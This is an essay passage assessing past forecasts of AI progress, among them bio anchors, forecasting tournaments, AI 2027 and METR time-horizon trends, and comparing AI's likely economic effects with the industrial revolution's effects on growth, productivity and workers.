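Even the systematic studies favor technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten years of data, and people seldom compile that much data on a technology that failed. Picking successful technologies in advance is much harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked as coming breakthroughs and judged the magazine's forecasts poor. It recommends watching for components that are already improving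 quickly, such as chips and lasers, which amounts to trusting an existing trend over an expert's sense of what is promising. In Farmer and Lafond's collection, one technology in five had no reliable downward trend in cost, and the share is probably higher among technologies in general.

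## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Predictions about AI are older than the trends that forecasters now extend, and the early ones were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

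Simon generalised from a few programs that could prove simple theorems and play board games, and expected similar methods to reproduce the rest of human thinking. He had no series of measurements to extrapolate, so his record is a warning about expert enthusiasm more than about extrapolation. Forecasts based on data came much later, and many have underestimated the pace of progress.

### The bio anchors model

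In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated the biological anchors, or bio anchors, model to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology such as the computing a human brain does in a lifetime. Cotra then extended three trends to find when a developer could afford that much computation. She projected that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The median forecast was about 2050.

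Together, those rates give about 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year, or 32 doublings between 2025 and 2050. Actual growth has been much faster. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which adds 1.6. At 3.9 doublings a year, 32 doublings take a little over eight years, so they would be complete in 2033 instead of 2050. Scott Alexander reviewed the model in 2026 and also thought that its general approach was sound but its figure for algorithmic progress was much too low. Cotra had already moved the median to 2040 in 2022.

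Cotra's extrapolation gave a late date because it used growth rates that were too low. That error is already clear, although nobody can judge the date itself yet and the present growth rates may not last until 2033.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Three were about AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that occurred.

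| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are close to a single miss, because language models improved faster after 2022 than nearly anyone expected, and that raised all four results. If the questions had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have fitted the outcomes about 65 times better than the superforecasters' did. Because the questions weren't independent, the evidence that the experts understood AI better is much weaker than that.

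The superforecasters were too optimistic about some other new technologies. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about thirty times the actual amount. The experts' forecasts were even less accurate on both.

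In an earlier contest, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The computing result is weak evidence about AI, because some of the questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The crowd also did worse on the AI questions than on numerical questions in general, with an average score of 0.70 against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, though about 70% of its AI forecasts beat a guess that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

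Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, extends the record to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public again underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though what they predicted would happen in six months usually happened within six to eighteen. The finding that most groups underestimated progress supports a view Todd already held, as he had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030, but his own numerical forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

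The largest miss was in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw such progress. Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

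### A survey that came close

At the end of 2024, the forecasting newsletter AI Digest asked its readers what would happen in AI during 2025. The 421 people who replied were unusual in that half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

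| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

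A model scores 0 on RE-Bench if it fails to improve on the starting code and 1 if it matches a human expert. On average, the median respondent predicted 90% of the actual gain. Timing partly explains the last line, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of 24%, while the survey was open. Respondents who answered after the announcement had much less progress left to predict.

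The forecasts were most clearly wrong on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning, and Epoch AI found that some of them had not extended the existing trend in scores, but had predicted a modest score because the benchmark seemed hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. With so few explanations, it is uncertain how much each mistake contributed.

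Extending a curve didn't always help, however. SWE-Bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Some respondents who gave high forecasts argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. They expected the score to approach 90%, where they thought it would level off, but it reached only 81%. On RE-Bench, a few people forecast scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest average that the tasks allow.

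People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think those gains reveal little about when AI will be able to do everything people do.

### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's own check of the scenario's numerical predictions, puts progress during 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

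The headline figure for the pace of progress depends on how the authors combined the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gives between 58% and 66%, while averaging over the fifteen individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The authors prefer the lower range because they care more about what AI can do with computing power than about the computing power itself. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had done the grading, estimated the pace at about 75% using newer data.

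Scores on SWE-Bench Verified again rose more slowly than expected. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The result for the time horizon at 80% success depends on which forecast is used. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, because that curve contained an error, so critics who tested the curve found the forecast too optimistic.

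The scenario's takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating programming to far exceeding people, begins about 21 months after publication and ends after 32. If progress continued at the measured 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures would become 32 and 49 months, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

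Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the authors, have changed their personal forecasts several times since. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) traces how their dates moved later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again in August. Most of these forecasts concern an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

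| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | about a year and a half earlier |
| August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of METR's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The first change matters more. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 70 minutes, three working years is 12.3 doublings away. With steady exponential growth, the faster doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months and the lower threshold by another six. (The authors' model also lets growth accelerate, so its dates are earlier than this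 sum implies.)

The November change was larger than it looks in the table, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using it. In August, Lifland had put only a 10% chance on an automated coder arriving before June 2027. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

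Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues estimate from it that AI has made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. A result that unlikely is a good reason to doubt the model, but the result also needs caution because outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it.

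Simpler methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgment about research gave the second half of 2027, and extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff say they get from AI gave mid-2028. These calculations don't confirm one another much, because they all rely on recent data from the same company.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument a year before *AI 2027*. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, extrapolated trends in compute and algorithms and called general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A scorecard from mid-2026 covers eight of its predictions and rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The scorecard's compiler used Claude for much of the research and drafting, and some of the grades are debatable.

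The three successful forecasts are the ones closest to trend extrapolation. Aschenbrenner expected models to outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, investment to head towards a trillion dollars, and training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. Training compute has since grown faster, at about fivefold a year.

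Aschenbrenner wrongly expected openly available models to fall behind as American companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026, the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading models. The very best models are still closed, but much of his advice to governments depended on a lead that others could not copy within months.

The essay's most important prediction, that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is still unresolved. The scorecard lists revenue as well behind the roughly $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched. According to Todd, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached that level in July 2026, so the grade could change within weeks of being given, depending on which companies' revenue counts.

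### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the survey about 2025. In January 2026, when the leading model was Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The median was a little above the long-run trend because the recent pace might be faster. METR's staff had similar expectations. In an informal poll of about a dozen of them, the average chance was 68% for passing 16 hours and 29% for passing 32.

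On 5 March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, partly because of METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents had also already written a C compiler and a web browser, which would take people weeks or months, though both projects had unusually precise specifications. And Cotra suspected that very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones. If so, an AI that could reliably do two weeks' work might be able to make progress on a project of any size by dividing it among many copies of itself.

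Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November. Taken at face value, that is close to the January median and barely a quarter of the March figure.

The March guess was based on about the right growth rate. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 at the end of December takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is almost exactly the pace METR reported in November. At that pace, 12 hours in February should have become about 75 by 20 November. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high or the new tasks give lower readings. The first is quite possible, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 went down to 5.3 hours, which would have grown to only 33 at the same pace. Cotra had warned against taking the 12 hours literally, but the new forecast still relied heavily on it.

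The change of tasks makes it harder to choose between these explanations. METR's smaller revision in January changed the estimates for individual models by between −57% and +55%. If the November revision changed estimates by similar amounts, 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to between 17 and 63 hours on the old ones. The January forecast's range covers much of that interval, and the March guess is above it. But November's new tasks are far longer than the old ones, so the shift may have been larger. Nguyen and Fithian had advised readers in October to check how difficulty for AI relates to the time humans take whenever a set of tasks grows to include longer ones.

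The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a second check that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. In January Cotra forecast that the top score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174, so progress was about a third faster than forecast. In August Cotra also reviewed ten predictions about particular tasks, from planning a wedding to solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than expected. If the time horizon had also grown a third faster than Cotra assumed in January, it would reach about 41 hours by the end of the year. It was probably right to raise the forecast moderately, but a single model was not enough evidence to raise it fourfold.

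### Which way the misses ran

A common view is that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effects on the world. The record supports only part of this.

| Forecasts | Benchmarks | Money | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2019–2023 | too low | slightly too high | too many research papers |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | about right | too low by almost half | too much public concern |
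| *AI 2027*, on 2025 | too high on software repairs | slightly too low | too much speed-up of research |
| Todd's review, to October 2026 | too low | mostly too low | about right on jobs and GDP |

The Metaculus result on financial questions was weak enough that it could be due to chance, and those questions were about things like technology companies' share prices. Revenue is a better measure of what customers will pay for AI, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. The median respondent to the survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

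Some of that gap came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the real total was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, and even threefold growth from the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed that by July. *AI 2027* had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

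Forecasters overestimated how much the public would care. The survey's median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Todd and most of the forecasters he compares correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

The category "real-world effects" is therefore too broad for its forecasts to share a single bias. Companies can sell more AI within months of improving it, whereas national output and public opinion depend on millions of people changing what they do. High revenue also doesn't show that AI can do long jobs unaided. In the same year that *AI 2027*'s revenue forecasts proved too low, its forecast horizons were more than a hundred times longer than those OpenAI and Google see in their own work, according to Naam's figures.

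Danger is harder to forecast. Survey respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had reasoned that models would not be able to invent new threats. They also wrongly doubted that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training, which was the other way to reach the threshold.

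### Whether extrapolation beat judgment

In the most direct test, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The result covers all 38 questions, including many outside AI. The rules also had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

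The difficulty in forecasting AI progress is choosing which trend to extend. Todd mainly blames this for his forecasts being too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. Cotra made much the same compromise in January 2026 and did well on the time horizon. Cotra's January median for the end of 2026, which adjusted the trend slightly, is 0.2 doublings below METR's 27 hours. That is closer than either mechanical forecast. The long-run trend is about half a doubling below METR's figure, and extending the recent four-month doubling time from Claude Opus 4.5 would have given about 48 hours, which is 0.8 doublings above it. The March guess, which abandoned the trend after one result, was further off than both, at least 1.9 doublings above.

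Forecasts also depend on how the forecaster extends the trend. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. Someone who treats the first rise as two percentage points will expect 10% to become 12%, and will be surprised when a low score rises quickly. Todd found that his forecasts improved after he corrected this and gave the faster trend more weight.

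Forecasters had no trend to extrapolate for famous mathematical problems, because AI had solved none of them before 2026. Most researchers relied on judgment instead and were wrong by almost three decades. AI scores on hard problems with known answers had risen steeply, but using that trend also required judgment about whether the two kinds of problem were alike.

Among the forecasts made from METR's data, those that extended the trend line have been more accurate so far. Schrittwieser's prediction of an eight-hour horizon came true early, while the Wharton team's S-curve failed within weeks. Both tests cover about a year, and accuracy over such periods may not carry over to longer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on risks by 2100. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One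 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

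## The comparison with the industrial revolution: from muscle to brain work

Most AI trends cover less than twenty years, so people who want to look further ahead often turn to economic history. They usually compare AI with the industrial revolution, when engines took over work that had needed muscle, as AI may take over work that needs a brain. They draw three different conclusions from this: that economic growth could jump to a much faster rate, that the change will take decades, and that displaced workers will find new jobs.

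### From Wiener to Hinton

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the comparison in 1947, when only a handful of electronic computers existed. In *Cybernetics*, he described the first industrial revolution as the devaluation of the human arm. No labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected computers to devalue the brain in the same way, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive this second revolution, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first, but he thought people of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone wanted to buy.

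In a 1983 chapter reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. He observed that farmers could have delayed the switch to tractors by feeding their horses less. But tractors kept improving, and horses need a minimum amount of food. Leontief thought that, for the same reason, lower wages can protect workers from machines only for a while.

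Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to show that rising output per worker does not prove that workers are becoming more valuable. If a farm's harvest stays at 1,000 tonnes while tractors replace 90 of its 100 horses, the harvest per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 100.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT popularized the comparison in their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age*. In an extract in the magazine Policy Options, they argue that computers are doing for mental power what the steam engine did for muscle power. They call the present an inflection point, meaning that the curve is starting to bend upwards, not that growth is about to slow. They expect great abundance, but hard times for workers with only ordinary skills. According to a 2014 WBUR radio report on the book, the machines of the first machine age complemented people, while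 today's more often replace them.

The best-known recent version of this comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In an interview on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025), he said that the industrial revolution made human strength more or less irrelevant and that AI will do the same to intelligence. In *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), he expects this to happen much faster than industrialisation did and thinks AI will probably replace most jobs that consist of mundane intellectual work.

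In the interview, Hinton also extrapolated METR's trend, using a seven-month doubling time, and expected AI to handle months-long software projects within a few years. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Reaching a working month from there requires five doublings, which would take three years at the seven-month pace he used and a year and a half at the pace METR reported in November 2026.

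Such warnings have often come too early. In the 1960s Wiener wrote that unemployment caused by automation was "no longer conjectural", but American unemployment fell to 3.5% by 1969. In 1982 Leontief wrote that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because machines were taking over the functions of the human nervous system (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2016). About 100 million Americans had jobs that year. By 2025 more than 160 million did, and the share of adults in work was slightly higher. This record is a good reason to distrust any predicted date for mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence that mass unemployment can't happen, because the computers of 1982 could do only a small part of what people do with their brains.

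### Whether economic growth can jump to a faster rate

Someone in 1750 who extrapolated from the growth of the previous thousand years would not have predicted the industrial revolution. Tom Davidson emphasizes this in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, where he examines whether AI could bring "explosive growth" before 2100. He defines this as world output growing by more than 30% a year. The growth rates below are rough figures from the report.

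| Growth in world output per year | Time to double | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | ancient farming societies |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | the centuries before industrialisation |
| 3% | 23 years | recent decades |
| 30% | 2.6 years | never so far |

Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Over the past 150 years, however, output per person in the richest economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. Forecasters who extend the trend of the last 150 years therefore get very different results from those who extend the trend of the last 10,000.

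Davidson explains both patterns with one mechanism. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Each round of this loop made the next one faster. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began having fewer children as they became richer, so extra output stopped producing extra people. Growth then settled at a constant rate. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, and the loop would start again.

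A simple formula shows how such a loop behaves. Let Y be the size of the economy and let its growth rate be

g = a · Y^b

If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and Y reaches infinity after 1/(b · g) years, where g is today's growth rate. For example, if g is 3% and b is 0.5, the first three doublings take about 20, 14 and 10 years, and the formula gives infinity after about 67 years.

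Davidson cites a curve of this type that fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE and reaches infinity in 2047. If b is one half and infinity is twenty years away, the formula implies that the world economy should now be growing by about 10% a year. It is growing by about 3%, so the curve has already failed as a short-term forecast, and the case for explosive growth has to rest on the mechanism.

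The older data are also poor, because nobody measured output in 10,000 BCE. Second Thoughts' blog post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* relies partly on the same history, and one of its readers points out that on a logarithmic scale the record looks like several straight lines joined together, with the latest starting in 1950. If that is right, the growth rate can jump, but there have been too few jumps to estimate when the next one might come.

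Wiener warned against using long runs of statistics that cover very different conditions. He saw little use in treating steel industry statistics from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, as a single series. His warning applies to fitting one curve to 12,000 years of history, and equally to assuming that the 2% trend would continue if a technology changed how economies grow.

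Economists also object that explosive growth, at 30% a year, would be far outside anything the world has seen. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the survey did not mention AI or the longer history of growth, and the respondents rated their own expertise at six out of ten.

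The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, so another of the critics' objections, that no part of the economy shows explosive growth, is no longer true. New industries often grow very quickly from a small base, though, so the objection still applies to any sector large enough to affect the world economy.

The objection that ideas are getting harder to find is more serious. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years, but the growth rate of output per person has stayed the same. Davidson accepts this and argues that without AI the 2% trend will probably decline, because slower population growth will also slow growth in the number of researchers. He therefore considers continued steady growth one of the less likely outcomes, and both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

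### How long steam and electricity took

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly can point to the same history. James Watt improved the steam engine between 1765 and 1776, raising the share of coal's energy it captured from about 1% to more than 3%. But the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830 (Kishtainy, 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). Until then, the industries that used it were too small a part of the economy. If industries that make up 2% of an economy become 5% more productive each year, national productivity rises by only 0.1% a year.

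Electricity also took decades to transform factory productivity. Thomas Edison opened a public power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the decade that followed. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

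| Technology | Early practical use | Clear gain in productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's engine, 1776 | Britain, after 1830 | more than 50 years |
| Electricity | public power stations, 1882 | American factories, 1920s | about 40 years |
| Computers | microprocessor, 1971 | United States, mid-1990s | about 25 years |

This sequence is weak evidence that the delay for AI will be ten or fifteen years, because it has only three cases and their start dates are open to argument. Counting from the first business computers in the early 1950s, for example, would raise the last figure to more than 40 years. Kishtainy reports that computing raised productivity faster and by more than steam had, and thinks AI's effects may arrive sooner than those of earlier technologies, though they have been modest so far.

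Crafts's explanation suggests watching how quickly people take up AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached revenue of about $100 billion a year in July 2026, which is less than 0.1% of world output. That share would pass 2% in about three years if it tripled every year, but would take twelve years if it grew by 30% a year. Revenue is a crude measure of economic effect, but the comparison shows how much the length of the delay depends on how fast use grows.

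AI reaches customers over networks and computers they already own, so companies don't have to put up new buildings, but they still need time to decide which work to hand over, who checks it and who is responsible for mistakes. Second Thoughts argues that this kind of delay exists because people need time to retrain and can't move freely between roles, whereas a company could reassign AI workers at will. That would shorten the delay only once AI could do most of a job without people, which it currently can't.

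None of this is evidence against the trend in capability. Engines kept improving while their effect on national productivity was too small to see. A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect METR's trend line to keep rising and the economy to change little for a decade.

### Where the displaced workers went

The industrial revolution took even longer to raise wages. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, whose work Kishtainy summarises, output per worker in Britain rose for decades while real wages stagnated. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century.

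In the 1770s, new machines made cotton yarn so cheap that they put home spinners out of work, but cheap yarn also created a boom in weaving, and many spinners became handloom weavers. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that about a generation later, factories installed power looms that could each do the work of 10 to 20 handweavers, and this time few new jobs appeared. Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Factory workers' pay stayed at around 120 pence, so even a weaver who found a factory job earned about half as much as before.

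The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He was generalising from what had happened to spinners, although handloom weavers' pay had already collapsed. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book conceding that machinery could make workers redundant and worse off.

In the long run most people did find better-paid work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks, from a reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Kishtainy reports that reinstatement grew stronger in the later nineteenth century and the twentieth, with new jobs for engineers, machine technicians and telephone operators. Leontief's explanation, in his 1983 chapter, is that more powerful machines needed people to guide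 and control them, which took more and more mental skill.

People who had been paid for their strength therefore moved into work that used their brains, or their children did. If AI learns to do brain work too, there is no historical example of where people go next. Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist interviewed by Knowable Magazine, sees this as the main difference between AI and earlier technologies. AI that could do any cognitive task might leave few economic roles that only people can fill.

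New tasks do not always stay with people. Kishtainy lists telephone operators among the jobs that technology created, and Leontief uses them as an example of jobs that it destroyed. Automatic exchanges took decades to replace the operators, which gave most people time to move on. Second Thoughts suggests that AI will pass a threshold when it can learn new work faster than people can. The reader who questioned the post's growth chart doubts that AI adapts in this way. A 2024 model produced gibberish when asked to transcribe his father's handwritten documents, and no coaching would have helped, but a newer model did the job well. Waiting for a new model may still be quicker than retraining a person. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would double more than six times during a two-year retraining course.

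### "New jobs have always appeared" is also an extrapolation

Economists call the belief that there is a fixed amount of work the "lump of labour fallacy". In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine someone in the early 1900s rejecting this belief in the case of horses, because new jobs for them had always appeared. Railways had replaced the stagecoach, but they had also created work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States had grown sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, but by 1960 only three million horses were left.

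Lindy's law would also have been wrong about horses. They had been pulling loads for thousands of years, so it would have predicted thousands more. Industrial economies have kept creating jobs for people for about two centuries, and by the same law there is about a 9% chance that this pattern ends within the next twenty years. That estimate may be too high or too low, because the law leaves out everything we know about the machines.

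New jobs have kept appearing because people could always do many useful things that machines could not do, or could not do as cheaply. When a machine took over one task, plenty of others remained. Whether new jobs will keep appearing therefore depends largely on how many abilities AI acquires and what it costs to run. People are already arguing about this when they extrapolate AI's capabilities.

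The employment record is much longer than METR's and covers many countries and technologies, but each of those technologies could do only a narrow range of human work. METR's data cover only a few years and mostly software, but they measure the ability whose growth might break the pattern of job creation. People who dismiss METR's trend because all exponentials end should explain why the trend in job creation won't end too, and people who trust METR's trend should explain why two centuries of new jobs count for so little.

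The obvious weakness of the horse comparison is that people can learn thousands of jobs and horses only a few. An article in Commonweal replies that the argument depends less on whether people resemble horses than on whether machine learning is as disruptive as the internal combustion engine. People's versatility protects them as long as AI is less versatile than they are.

The economic principle of comparative advantage offers only a little comfort. Even if AI were better at everything, people could still do useful work while computers were used for something more valuable. But no employer would pay $20 for an hour's work that AI could do equally well for $1. Horses could still pull a plough in 1960, but they had lost their jobs because the work was worth less than the cost of keeping them.

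### Bottlenecks and the wish for human company

Automating most work has a very different effect on output from automating all of it. Suppose an economy needs many kinds of task in fixed proportions, and a share s of its labour goes to tasks that AI cannot do. If AI does everything else almost for free, and all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/s. If 10% of the work still needs people, output can grow tenfold, and then it stops growing until somebody automates more of the work.

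This limit makes explosive growth hard to sustain. An economy that grows by 30% a year becomes 14 times as large in ten years, so the share of work that AI cannot do would have to be below about 7%. For twenty years of such growth, that share would have to be below 0.6%. Even so, growing tenfold over twenty years means growing by 12% a year, several times faster than any growth the world economy has sustained.

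Bottlenecks also raise wages. When only 10% of the work is left and everyone does it, each worker supports ten times as much output as before, and employers have to compete for workers. But if s falls to zero, workers are no longer scarce, and a person can earn no more than it costs to run an AI that does the same work. In this simple model, wages rise until automation is nearly complete and then collapse, so years of rising wages are poor evidence that wages are safe. The model also assumes that displaced workers can do whatever work remains, which was not true of the handloom weavers.

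Much of the work left for people may be physical. The economist William Nordhaus tested whether economies show signs of runaway acceleration and, according to Kishtainy, found most of the conditions for it far from met. Much of the economy consists of physical work, and machines would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers to take it over. If many office workers moved into such jobs, pay there might fall as more people competed for the same work.

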